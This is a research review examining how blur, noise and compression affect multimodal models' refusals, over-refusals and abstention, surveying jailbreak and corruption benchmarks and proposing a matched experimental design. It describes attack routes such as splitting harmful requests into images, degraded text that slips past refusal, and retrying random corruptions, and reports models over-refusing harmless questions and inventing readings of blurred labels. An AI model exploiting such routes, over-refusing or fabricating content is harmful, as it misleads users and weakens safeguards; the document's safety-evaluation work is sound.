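# Does safety behavior survive ordinary sensor degradation in multimodal models?

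## What sensor degradation and safety behavior are, and why they might interact

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images or audio as well as text. A model's safety behavior consists of refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and admitting when it cannot make out an input. Developers train models to do all three, though they train the third less consistently. Sensor degradation is ordinary damage to a photograph or recording before it reaches the model, caused by dim light, movement, background noise or heavy compression. Most tests of refusal use either clean inputs or deliberate attacks, so they leave out the many real photographs that have only ordinary damage.

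Suppose a user photographs a printed page that asks for help making a poison. If the photograph is sharp, the model should refuse, as it would if the user had typed the same words. Now suppose the camera focused on the table behind the page, so the letters are blurred. The right response then depends on legibility, meaning whether the model can still recover the content. If it can, the request is as harmful as before and the model should still refuse. If it can't, the model should say that it cannot read the page. This is abstention, which means declining because the input does not support an answer. The reason for declining is different from that in a refusal, even when the two replies sound alike.

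Blurred text can still be readable, though, depending on who or what is reading it. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a model fine-tuned to read text that counts as illegible, using videos in which the person filming walks backwards until the median text height shrinks from 28 pixels to about 11. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) documents altered writing that people read easily but models do not. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models could largely transcribe pages that were hard to read but not illegible, but refused them less often than clear ones.

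### How an image reaches the part that refuses

A vision-language model, which takes images and text, usually has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what is there. A projector (also called a connector) converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted image with the user's text and writes the reply. Designs differ mainly in the middle part. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three models. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small neural network as its projector, InstructBLIP uses a module that condenses the picture into summary vectors, and IDEFICS feeds the picture into the language model through extra attention layers.

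Balaji and colleagues point out that developers apply most safety training through text. That training doesn't guarantee that the encoder and projector will map a picture of a harmful request to vectors near those produced by the same words typed out.

There is fairly direct evidence that models often refuse harmful requests less when the request includes a picture. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models equivalent harmful requests, once as text and once as text combined with a picture. All six refused less often when there was a picture. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from 82 to 50 percent, GPT-5.4-mini's from 83 to 57 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 69 to 47. LLaVA, an older open model, refused only 42 percent of the text requests and under 1 percent of those with a picture. On the four open models, an automated judge found that 83 to 98 percent of the unrefused replies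 at least partly addressed the harmful intent, so poor comprehension does not explain the drop.

*MMALIGNER* gives a geometric explanation. In a model's internal vector space, typed requests that the model refuses lie, on average, in a particular direction from harmless ones. The researchers took that direction from text alone and moved the vectors of harmless image inputs along it. At a set distance, the models refused 68 to 92 percent of them. Moving the vectors equally far backwards or sideways produced refusals in at most 18 percent. So the models can still refuse when an image is present, but harmful image inputs tend to fall short of the threshold that triggers refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92 percent of harmful text inputs passed that threshold, against 43 percent of harmful multimodal inputs. Consistent with this, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found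 that steering models with refusal directions learned from text made them refuse more unsafe images, without any multimodal training data.

An attached image does not always weaken refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models and found that five refused typed harmful requests more than 90 percent of the time, regardless of the attached image. When the text was instead a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown, so that any harmful content was in the picture alone, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent across models. Adding a harmful picture to a plainly typed harmful request lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate by 14 points, compared with 32 points in *MMALIGNER*, where the request was split between picture and text. The most likely interpretation is that refusal depends on the text and weakens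 as the harmful content moves into the image. Li and colleagues also located about 88 neurons per model, under 0.01 percent of the total, whose removal cut refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 points, but they found at most nine in any model for harmful images.

Safety training on text transfers partially to images. After Balaji and colleagues trained a model on text alone to stop giving certain harmful answers, harmful pictures drew such answers only 0.4 percent of the time. But writing the same requests out as images recovered 58 to 69 percent of the suppressed behavior. This appears to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose models refused harmful text inside images more often than harmful pictures. The models Balaji and colleagues used date from 2023 and were trained differently, which may explain the conflict.

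All this concerns clean images. Degradation could make matters worse by destroying content, so that the model never recovers the request, or by leaving the content readable but moving the internal vectors further from where refusals start. The second possibility is plausible because a model can read text correctly and still use it differently from typed text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found that models which read the text in an image correctly still reason better from typed text, and *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models treat rendered text differently from typed text even when their transcriptions are almost perfect.

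Sensor degradation may also have very little effect on safety behavior. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training images often contain them.

### Where corruptions come from

A corruption is the kind of change that sensors, lenses, lighting, storage or transmission cause in an input, without anyone intending to make the model fail. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set for images, which simulates 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Common corruptions in speech include street noise, background chatter and wind.

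Noise in low light starts with the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect n of them on average will be off by about √n. With 10,000 photons the error is 1 percent of the signal. With 100 it is 10 percent. The camera then amplifies the weak signal, and the error along with it. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, write the recorded image as the clean signal plus four noise terms:

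N = N_shot + N_read + N_band + N_q

Here N_shot is the photon error just described. N_read comes from the electronics that turn charge into voltage and read it out. N_band shifts whole rows of pixels together, leaving faint stripes, and N_q is the rounding error from storing a continuous voltage as one of a limited number of levels. In very dark scenes, a slight error in the value the camera uses for pure black also matters, because amplification of 100 times or more turns it into a color cast, often purplish, in the shadows.

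Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. In an out-of-focus photograph, light from each point spreads over a small disc, while motion during the exposure spreads it along a line. The averaging removes thin strokes and sharp edges first and leaves large shapes and colors nearly intact. Blur can therefore make the words on a page unreadable while leaving a gun in a photograph easy to recognize.

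JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each one coarsely. Strong compression makes the block edges visible and adds ripples around letters. Downscaling merges neighboring pixels into one, and it often happens after the user has sent a good photograph. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured this on current services. Claude receives an 8000 by 6000 drone photograph at less than a third of its original width, so a car that spanned 20 pixels now spans about 6. OpenAI's default setting returns an error for the same file. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capital letters 4.2 pixels tall to read a printed code half the time on a small image, and 12 pixels tall on the largest. The user doesn't see this loss because the copy on their screen is still sharp.

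Real photographs combine several of these kinds of degradation. The low-light phone setting in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) mostly involves sensor noise, glare and defocus. *MDPBench* (2026) includes photographs of pages and screens with reflections, shadows, slight blur and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. Such damage can impair even specialist software. In *DocPTBench* (2025), the error score of the document reader MonkeyOCR rose from 14.6 on digital originals to 46.4 on photographs of them.

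How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's accuracy. So is the severity setting of a corruption, which describes only the change made to the pixels. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that a strong change in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest setting of a frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

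### Four ways to fail

The most discussed failure is answering a harmful request. Papers usually measure it by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and tend to call this the attack success rate even when no one is attacking the model. The rate can be misleading when images are degraded. If the page in the second photograph is too blurred to read, the rate falls to zero even though the model hasn't recognized the request as harmful.

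Over-refusal, refusing a harmless request, is the opposite error, and an irrelevant image can trigger it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Refusals rose from 12 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12 to 46 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral instructions, refusal rates for three of the four hosted models stayed within 2 points. The effect also varied with the color and size of the blank image, though neither is relevant to the request. The same image also reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points, a modest safety gain alongside a large rise in over-refusal. If a blank image can shift the threshold for refusing, a grainy one might too, in either direction.

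A model can also miss harmful content in a picture. If a moderation service passes a dim photograph of a weapon, it has failed even though no user asked for anything harmful, and a count of refusals would not show the failure. Refusal is also not always the right response to a harmful picture, since the user may have a harmless question about it. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on harmless instructions paired with harmful images, and the best model gave a reply that was both helpful and safe only 12.9 percent of the time.

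The remaining failure is a confident answer about something the model could not make out. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in scientific charts that could not be inferred from the rest of the chart. GPT-5.2 made up content in 96 percent of cases, for example reading a blurred "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support". Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was about as good at describing clean charts, expressed uncertainty in 71 percent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) traces similar inventions on damaged historical documents to models relying on what text is likely in the language. Newer models do better on some tasks. For example, none of the seven that Vohra and Xu tested tended to claim they had read a code that was far too small to read. On multiple-choice questions about details lost in large photographs, however, two Gemini models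 gave confident wrong answers in 43 and 48 percent of cases, compared with 5 and 9 percent for two Claude models.

Reducing one of these failures can increase another, so a single score can mislead. A model that refused every blurry image would never help with the poison, but it would be useless to anyone whose old phone takes blurry photos. Instructing a model to be cautious can also make it less helpful. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. The models then declined questions they had answered from the same images without the instruction, although measurements of their internal states showed that the images still influenced them.

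### Random damage and searched-for damage

Suppose the photograph shows a garden, and the user types a harmful request alongside it. In dim light, the sensor adds a little noise to every pixel, and this noise doesn't depend on how the model will respond. An attacker can instead use a program to search for tiny pixel changes that make the model comply. To a person, both images may look like slightly grainy gardens. The attacker's changes are called an adversarial perturbation, and the image containing them is a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

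Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in mathematical form for image classifiers, and it carries over to refusals. Let h(x) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to input x and 0 if it does not. Then

average-case fragility = the expected value of h(c(x)), with the corruption c drawn at random from a stated distribution C

adversarial fragility = the largest value of h(x + δ), over all changes δ no larger than a budget b

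A model can fail rarely on average and still be vulnerable to attack. If one noise pattern in a million makes the model comply, the average-case failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who can find that pattern succeeds every time. The two definitions also need not cover the same changes. Heavy defocus alters an image far more than a typical attack budget permits, so a model could resist every small perturbation and still fail on a badly focused page.

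The same out-of-focus image can be an honest mistake or a jailbreak, depending on whether the user defocused the camera on purpose. A user without the skill to design an attack can also try many random corruptions. If each one has an independent 1 percent chance of drawing a harmful answer, a user who tries 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The two questions are whether safety behavior holds when ordinary corruptions degrade the input and, where it fails, whether that failure predicts how the same model will fare against someone searching for the worst input. Such a link would be useful because blurring a few hundred test images takes much less work than mounting a serious attack. Without it, a model that does well on blurred and noisy images could still be easy to break, and developers would have to test against both corruptions and attacks.

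## How corruption benchmarks and jailbreak tests measure different things

Corruption benchmarks and jailbreak tests come from separate fields and measure different failures. Researchers use corruption benchmarks to count a model's wrong answers on ordinary images that have been degraded, and jailbreak tests to count its harmful answers to harmful requests. Neither kind of test, as researchers usually run them, shows whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the photograph is poor.

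### Corruption error

ImageNet-C, the Hendrycks and Dietterich benchmark, tests whether a classifier can name the object in a damaged photograph. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph in a standard labeled collection.

Let E(s,c) be the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the model with a reference model:

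CE_c = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the tested model ÷ the same sum for the reference model

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. CE_c divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an early neural network, so that harder corruptions don't dominate the average. Fog, for example, hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 percent, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

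A model can get a low mCE just by being good at clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

relative CE_c = sum over s of [E(s,c) − E_clean] for the tested model ÷ the same sum for the reference model

The newer networks made fewer errors overall than AlexNet, but corruption added about as many errors as it had for AlexNet, so they had not improved by this measure.

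Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do" as the reference. That is reasonable for AlexNet, which gets 43.5 percent of clean images wrong, but not for a reference that almost never fails, as is normally the case with harmful answers from a well-trained model. Suppose the reference model gives one harmful answer to 500 blurred requests and the tested model gives five. The ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points. If the reference model gives two harmful answers instead of one, the ratio falls to 2.5 without any change in the tested model. If it gives none, the ratio is undefined. For rare failures, it is much safer to report the raw counts and their difference.

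### What accuracy benchmarks have found

Saxena and colleagues extended this approach to vision-language models. VLM-RobustBench has 49 distortions, of which 42 have three severities and seven, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison tests nine open models on 869 MMBench questions, mostly about what is visible in a picture, and 532 harder, exam-style questions from MMMU-Pro. A later version of the benchmark covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, with the same main findings.

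A strong form of resampling (the interpolation that software performs when it enlarges an image) reduced MMBench accuracy more than any other setting for all nine models, by 26 to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their highest severity. Heavy JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than one point for the Qwen and InternVL models.

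Even within a single corruption, greater severity did not reliably increase these losses. In 30 percent of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro, a stronger setting reduced accuracy less than a weaker one. With frosted-glass blur, the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting and 4.1 at the strongest. Some of the smaller reversals could be chance, since another draw of the noise, or another few hundred questions, could undo a reversal of half a point. Saxena and colleagues attribute such reversals to the models rather than to chance because a fixed random seed produces the same damaged image every time, but a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable. The frosted-glass result is more convincing because it is larger and also appears in the InternVL models.

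Some damage even seems to help. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo et al., 2025) reports that accuracy can rise when an image departs from what people would call good quality. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li et al., 2025) examines gains of this kind and concludes that most were accidental. Accuracy had risen slightly, but the models' confidence had become a worse guide to whether they were right.

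Sui and colleagues also noticed that many benchmark questions can't measure robustness, because models give the same answer whatever happens to the image. From a pool of about 4,000 questions they selected 849, favoring those on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. Across 19 corruptions at five severities, 13 larger models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points. Because the selection favored fragile questions, these figures overstate the loss on typical ones. Qwen2.5-VL, the best model on clean images, lost the most. Having more correct answers to lose only partly explains this, since it also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy (17 percent) than Emu3-Chat, the weakest model on clean images (12 percent).

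*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 corruptions and 34 capabilities. On a smaller version of the benchmark, 11 models averaged 65.0 percent on clean images and 60.1 percent on corrupted ones. Blur was the most harmful family, at 55.1 percent. Where a corruption has no natural maximum, Qiu and colleagues set the top severity at the strongest level at which people can still recognize the image. A safety test could use the same rule, though an image that people can recognize may still defeat a model. Qiu and colleagues also compared simulated motion blur with real motion blur. On a measure of distance between sets of images, real blurred photographs were closer to simulated ones (15.9) than to sharp ones (22.9). This result is encouraging for motion blur at one severity, but it is little evidence about the other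 39 corruptions.

All of these benchmarks measure accuracy, which doesn't reliably indicate whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Given a blurred photograph of a gun, a model might lose a point for failing to identify the make but still recognize the object as a gun and refuse to help convert it to automatic fire. A corruption can also weaken refusal without lowering accuracy. Multiple-choice tests also give no credit for abstaining, so a response that the picture is unreadable gets the same zero as a wrong guess.

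### A pilot with base and aligned models

*Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, a small 2026 pilot by Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, tested whether training a model to be helpful and harmless changes its robustness to corruption. It compared four base models with versions that had gone through further training, applying four ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities to images from four question sets. It then divided each aligned model's mean corruption error by its base model's, so a ratio below 1 means the aligned model was more robust. The average ratios were 0.64 for Qwen2-VL-2B, 0.90 for Gemma-3-4B, 1.10 for InternVL2.5-2B and 1.19 for a model labeled Gemma-3-7B.

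This spread is weak evidence about safety because the pilot measured correct answers to ordinary questions and never tested refusal. Mireku and colleagues call it "entirely open" whether corruption erodes safety. That is a fair description of what their own data can show, but a little too strong given experiments like the one by Song and colleagues on hard-to-read pages.

The samples are also tiny, with 50 questions per dataset for InternVL and 10 for the other models. With 10 questions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. The reported sample sizes may also be wrong. Gemma-3-4B's base version scored 54 percent on a test that marks each answer right or wrong, which is impossible with 10 questions. InternVL's accuracies under corruption on the same test are all multiples of 10 percent, which would be very unlikely with 50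 questions. In one of those results, the base InternVL model improves from 20 to 50 percent as defocus blur gets stronger, which is much more likely to reflect noise in the data than a benefit from blur.

It is also unclear what "aligned" means here. The two Gemma base models had not been trained to follow instructions, and they got only 2 and 4 percent of questions about text in images right even when the images were clean. Comparing them with their aligned versions therefore largely measures whether a model can answer in the requested format. InternVL is the only pair with a properly matched starting point, and its extra training used a method that its developers presented as a way to improve reasoning. The pair's average of 1.10 also combines opposite results, from 0.83 on one question set to 1.42 on another.

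The pilot illustrates the denominator problem but also appears to contain a mistake. In an extended test of Qwen2-VL with 11 corruptions, the ratio of aligned to base error averaged 6.96 on one question set and reached 25.5 for one corruption. For another corruption the base value was zero, so the ratio was undefined. Mireku and colleagues warn against reading these ratios as harm from alignment, saying that the base model performed so badly that the denominator was close to zero. But a model that gets nearly everything wrong has an error close to 1. A base model compared with itself must also have a corruption error of exactly 1, yet the values in this test range from 0 to 0.68. The most likely explanation is that accuracies were used in place of errors.

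The Gemma-3-7B label is also a problem. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* lists sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A later model card, Google DeepMind's *gemma 3 270m* (2025), adds a 270-million version and lists image input only for the 4, 12 and 27 billion versions. Neither lists a 7-billion version, so readers can't identify the model that produced the pilot's highest ratio and its clearest case of alignment apparently doing damage.

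### What a jailbreak test counts

A jailbreak test starts with a list of harmful requests. The researchers set the attacker's budget, which can limit how much attackers may change the pixels, how many attempts they get, or whether they can see inside the model. The researchers then run the attack, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides whether each reply is harmful. The harmful-response rate is the share of replies judged harmful.

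*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. It combines each of 272 harmful requests, written by the team, with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying picture and two forms of delivery (typed, or written out inside an image), giving 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Across 16 models, the success rate ranged from 2.2 percent for GPT-5 to 78.4 percent for GLM-4.6V. Because GPT-5 was both the judge and the best performer, it would be good to have a second judge check its score.

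Changing only the style of wording moved the harmful-response rate by more than 40 points, so the rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers thought to include. It doesn't estimate how often real users get harmful answers. MMJailBench also uses a fixed set of inputs and doesn't search for more effective ones, so its rate isn't a true worst case. Other tests do search, and their rates generally rise with the search budget, which makes those rates hard to interpret unless the budget is reported.

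Counting harmful replies also loses information about what they contain. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared five earlier multimodal jailbreak datasets. All five used the harmful-response rate, and two used nothing else. The judge in OmniSafeBench-MM instead separately rates how harmful a reply is, whether it addresses the request, and how much detail it gives. The second rating would be especially useful with degraded images, where a model may misread the request and give a worrying answer to a different question.

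### Where the measurements come apart

| | Corruption benchmark | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Ordinary questions with known answers | Harmful requests |
| Changes to the input | A fixed list, chosen without regard to the model | Attacks that someone designed or searched for |
| Summary | Average over corruptions and severities | Share of requests on which the attack works |
| Denominator | Often a reference model's errors | All harmful requests, including any the model misread |
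| Scoring | Answer key | A judge, usually another model |
| Harmless requests | All of them | Often none |

The average and worst-case rates of harmful answers can differ greatly for the same set of replies. Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests under 20 corruptions each. For 50 of the requests, exactly one corruption produces a harmful answer, and all other replies are refusals. The average rate is 50 out of 2,000, or 2.5 percent, but an attacker who can try all 20 corruptions succeeds on half of the requests. VLM-RobustBench includes a worst-case figure that lies between these two. It uses the single setting that does the most damage across a whole dataset, rather than the worst setting for each image.

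An average also depends on how common each corruption is. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness using the real-world frequency of corruptions, but their mCE gives every type equal weight, so snow counts as much as JPEG compression. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of harmful requests in badly blurred photographs and 1 percent in compressed ones, equal weighting gives an average of 5.5 percent. If one photograph in 20 is badly blurred and the rest are compressed, weighting by frequency gives 1.45 percent. A company that wants to estimate how often harmful requests from its users will get harmful answers needs the second calculation, which requires knowing how common each corruption is in their photographs.

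Scoring against an answer key is usually consistent, but a judge makes mistakes, and when harmful replies are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the harmful replies it correctly flags. Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of harmful replies and 2 percent of safe ones. If the true harmful-response rate is 1 percent, the measured rate will be about 2.9 percent. If degradation doubles the true rate to 2 percent, the measured rate will rise to about 3.8 percent, an increase of less than a third. The distortion is worse if the judge makes more mistakes on the vague, rambling replies that degraded images may produce, because its error rate would then change along with the harmful-response rate.

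A test without harmless requests can't detect over-refusal. If noise makes a model more cautious in general, its harmful-response rate will fall and it will seem safer.

### How illegible images can look safe

The most serious problem arises when the harmful request is in the image itself. Let L be the share of images that the model can read, and q the share of legible requests that receive a harmful answer. If an illegible request never receives one, then

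harmful-response rate = L × q

Here is what that can do, with invented numbers:

| Images | Legible | Legible requests answered | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Moderately blurred | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Heavily blurred | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Under moderate blur, the model is twice as likely to answer a harmful request that it can read, but the raw rate of harmful answers rises by only 1.1 points. Under heavy blur, the model is just as likely to answer a harmful request that it can read, but it can read so few that the raw rate drops to 1 percent, which makes the most degraded images look the safest. If the next version of the model could read 90 percent of the heavily blurred images and was no better at refusing, the raw rate would rise to 9 percent. The developer might then blame the new version for a weakness that the old one already had.

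The obvious remedy is to divide the number of harmful responses by the number of requests the model understood. Wang and colleagues call this a conditional rate, and it leaves out inputs that the model misread or answered irrelevantly. For requests written inside images, the raw harmful-response rate was 40.6 percent and the conditional rate was 42.3 percent. The correction was small because the images were clean and models misunderstood only about 4 percent of them, but with heavy blur it could change the result tenfold.

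The conditional rate can be too low, though, because the judge infers misunderstanding from the reply. A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model read the request. If the judge counts those refusals as understood, the denominator is too large.

Damage also changes which requests remain in the sample. Short requests in large print survive blur better than long ones in small print, and a model may be more or less willing to answer them for reasons unrelated to blur. A better comparison uses only the requests that are legible in both conditions. The sample also shrinks quickly. If only 30 of 300 requests remain legible and three of them receive harmful answers, the estimated rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 percent.

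### A matched design

A better experiment would pair every harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it in topic, length and layout. For example, one page might contain a question about how to make a poison, and the matching page a question about how to store the same chemical out of a child's reach. The researchers would show the model a clean and a corrupted version of each page.

Testing harmless requests as well as harmful ones helps identify the kind of failure. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones when the pages are clean, and blur reduces refusals of harmful requests to 85 percent. If refusals of harmless requests also fall, to 1 percent, the model has mainly become more willing to answer. If they rise to 15 percent, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would give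 the same result in both cases. A developer might fix the first problem by making the model refuse more readily, but that would not fix the second.

To check legibility, the researchers would ask the model to transcribe each page in a separate conversation and compare the result with the original text. They should send the same file, because some services shrink large images before the model sees them. A model may also decline to transcribe a harmful page that it can read, but if it can transcribe the harmless partner in the same print and under the same blur, the harmful page is probably legible too. This doesn't prove that the model used the words when it replied, but it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model couldn't read them. The researchers should count illegible pages separately, since the right response to those is to abstain.

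Repeat runs on unchanged inputs are just as important. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose a model sees 500 harmful requests on clean pages and again on blurred ones. It refuses 30 of them only when the page is clean and 18 only when it is blurred. The net change is 12 requests, or 2.4 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly √(30 + 18) ÷ 500, or 1.4 points, so the change could easily be chance. If rerunning the clean pages changes 40 decisions, most of the 48 changes under blur probably aren't caused by the blur.

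Counting changes in each direction is worthwhile even when the net effect is small. In VLM-RobustBench, the highest severities turned 4.5 percent of MMMU-Pro answers from right to wrong and 2.8 percent from wrong to right, so 7.3 percent of answers changed although the net loss was only 1.7 points. Corruptions with a random element, such as noise, also need several draws per image. Researchers can then report both the average over draws and the worst draw for each request, which gives a first idea of what a user could achieve by repeated sampling.

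The judge should see the original text of the request, but not the damaged image or any label showing which condition a reply came from. Otherwise, it might grade replies more leniently when it can't read the page.

Researchers need about 430 legible requests in each condition to show that the harmful-response rate has doubled from 5 to 10 percent. This assumes the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level) and treats the two conditions as separate samples. Pairing them can reduce the number somewhat. If only one page in ten stays legible, researchers would have to start with about 4,300 requests. MMJailBench, one of the larger recent tests, has 272 distinct harmful requests.

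## Experiments with a harmful request in text and an unrelated or noisy image

Researchers can avoid the legibility problem by typing the whole harmful request and attaching a picture that adds nothing to it. The request stays readable however poor the picture is, so if the model refuses when the picture is sharp and complies when the picture is grainy, illegibility can't explain the difference. People also send typed text with poor images in ordinary use, such as a question with a dim photograph of their garden.

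Even so, a request with a noisy picture differs from plain text in several ways. A full experiment would send each request four times: as text alone, with a blank image, with a clean photograph, and with the same photograph after adding noise. If R is the harmful-response rate in each condition, then

R_noisy − R_text = (R_blank − R_text) + (R_clean − R_blank) + (R_noisy − R_clean)

The first term on the right is the effect of attaching any image, the second is the effect of the photograph's content, and the third is the effect of the noise. Comparing noisy photographs with typed text gives only the sum of these three effects.

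### Gaussian noise and toxic replies

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured the third term. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This only roughly approximates sensor noise, which varies with the brightness of the scene. They gave three open models 1,200 prompts from the harder part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each reply for six kinds of toxicity, and a reply counted as harmful if any score was above 0.5.

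| Model | Clean image | Noisy image | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | +6.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | +2.4 | 2.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | +9.3 | 2.0 |

The last column does not come from the paper. It follows from the usual formula for two independent samples of n replies:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

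The standard error of LLaVA's change is √[(0.577 × 0.423 + 0.601 × 0.399) ÷ 1,200], or 2.0 percentage points. Chance often produces changes of up to about two standard errors, so LLaVA's 2.4-point change is within sampling error. The changes for InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 are 3.3 and 4.7 standard errors, which are too large to attribute to chance.

The samples are not independent, because the same prompts appear in both conditions and each rate is an average over three runs. The true standard error is probably smaller, so there may be a small real effect for LLaVA. But Wang and colleagues appear to have used one clean photograph for all the prompts, and the calculation doesn't allow for how much the result would change with a different one.

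These figures also come from a classifier that measures how offensive the language is, not whether the model refused. A politely worded recipe for poison would pass, and a refusal scores no better than a bland continuation. Most of InternVL2's increase was in coarse language. Profanity rose from 40.2 to 45.9 percent of replies, while threats rose from 2.5 to 3.2 percent and severe toxicity from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. Noise also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, from 59.9 to 54.4, so some of the change may reflect worse replies overall. The experiment is decent evidence that image noise can change the tone of a reply to typed text, but weak evidence that it makes a model give dangerous help.

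The paper's appendix repeats the test on four models from 2024 and early 2025, at noise levels of 30, 50 and 70 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values:

| Model | Clean | Noise 30 | Noise 50 | Noise 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VL-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

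All 12 results with noisy images are higher than the clean ones. Llama's largest increase, 3.1 points, is within sampling error by the same calculation, and Qwen's increase is clear only at the strongest noise. The other two models had clear increases at every level. The 12 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because each model's three share one clean result, and an unusually low clean result would inflate all three. The steady rise with noise strength is more convincing, although MiniGPT-4's rate reached 46.3 percent and then fell to 44.1 percent at the strongest noise.

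### Training on noisy images

Wang and colleagues blame the increases on training with only clean images, so they fine-tune the model on images with added noise. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, contains 4,467 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples. In half of the safety examples, the image relates to the request. The other half are typed requests, some alone and some with a random image, which is close to the situation in the noise test. The researchers added noise of varying strength to 70 percent of the training images and mainly adjusted the image encoder. The process took about three hours on one graphics processor.

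They offer a mathematical reason why this should help, which they call a conjecture. Let L(I) be the training loss on image I, meaning how far the model's reply is from the desired one, and let η be noise with standard deviation σ. For small σ,

expected value of L(I + η) ≈ L(I) + (σ²/2) × tr(H)

Here tr(H) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pixel, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the image. The first-derivative term drops out because the noise has a mean of zero. Training on noisy images lowers the left side, so it favors models with low curvature, whose replies change little when the pixels change.

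The researchers compared their version of each model with one trained on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, without noise. Each cell in this table gives the rate of toxic replies with a clean image and then with a noisy one:

| Model | Original | VLGuard, no noise in training | Robust-VLGuard, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5 → 57.2% | 27.7 → 39.9% | 29.9 → 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7 → 60.1% | 50.3 → 52.3% | 43.6 → 42.3% |
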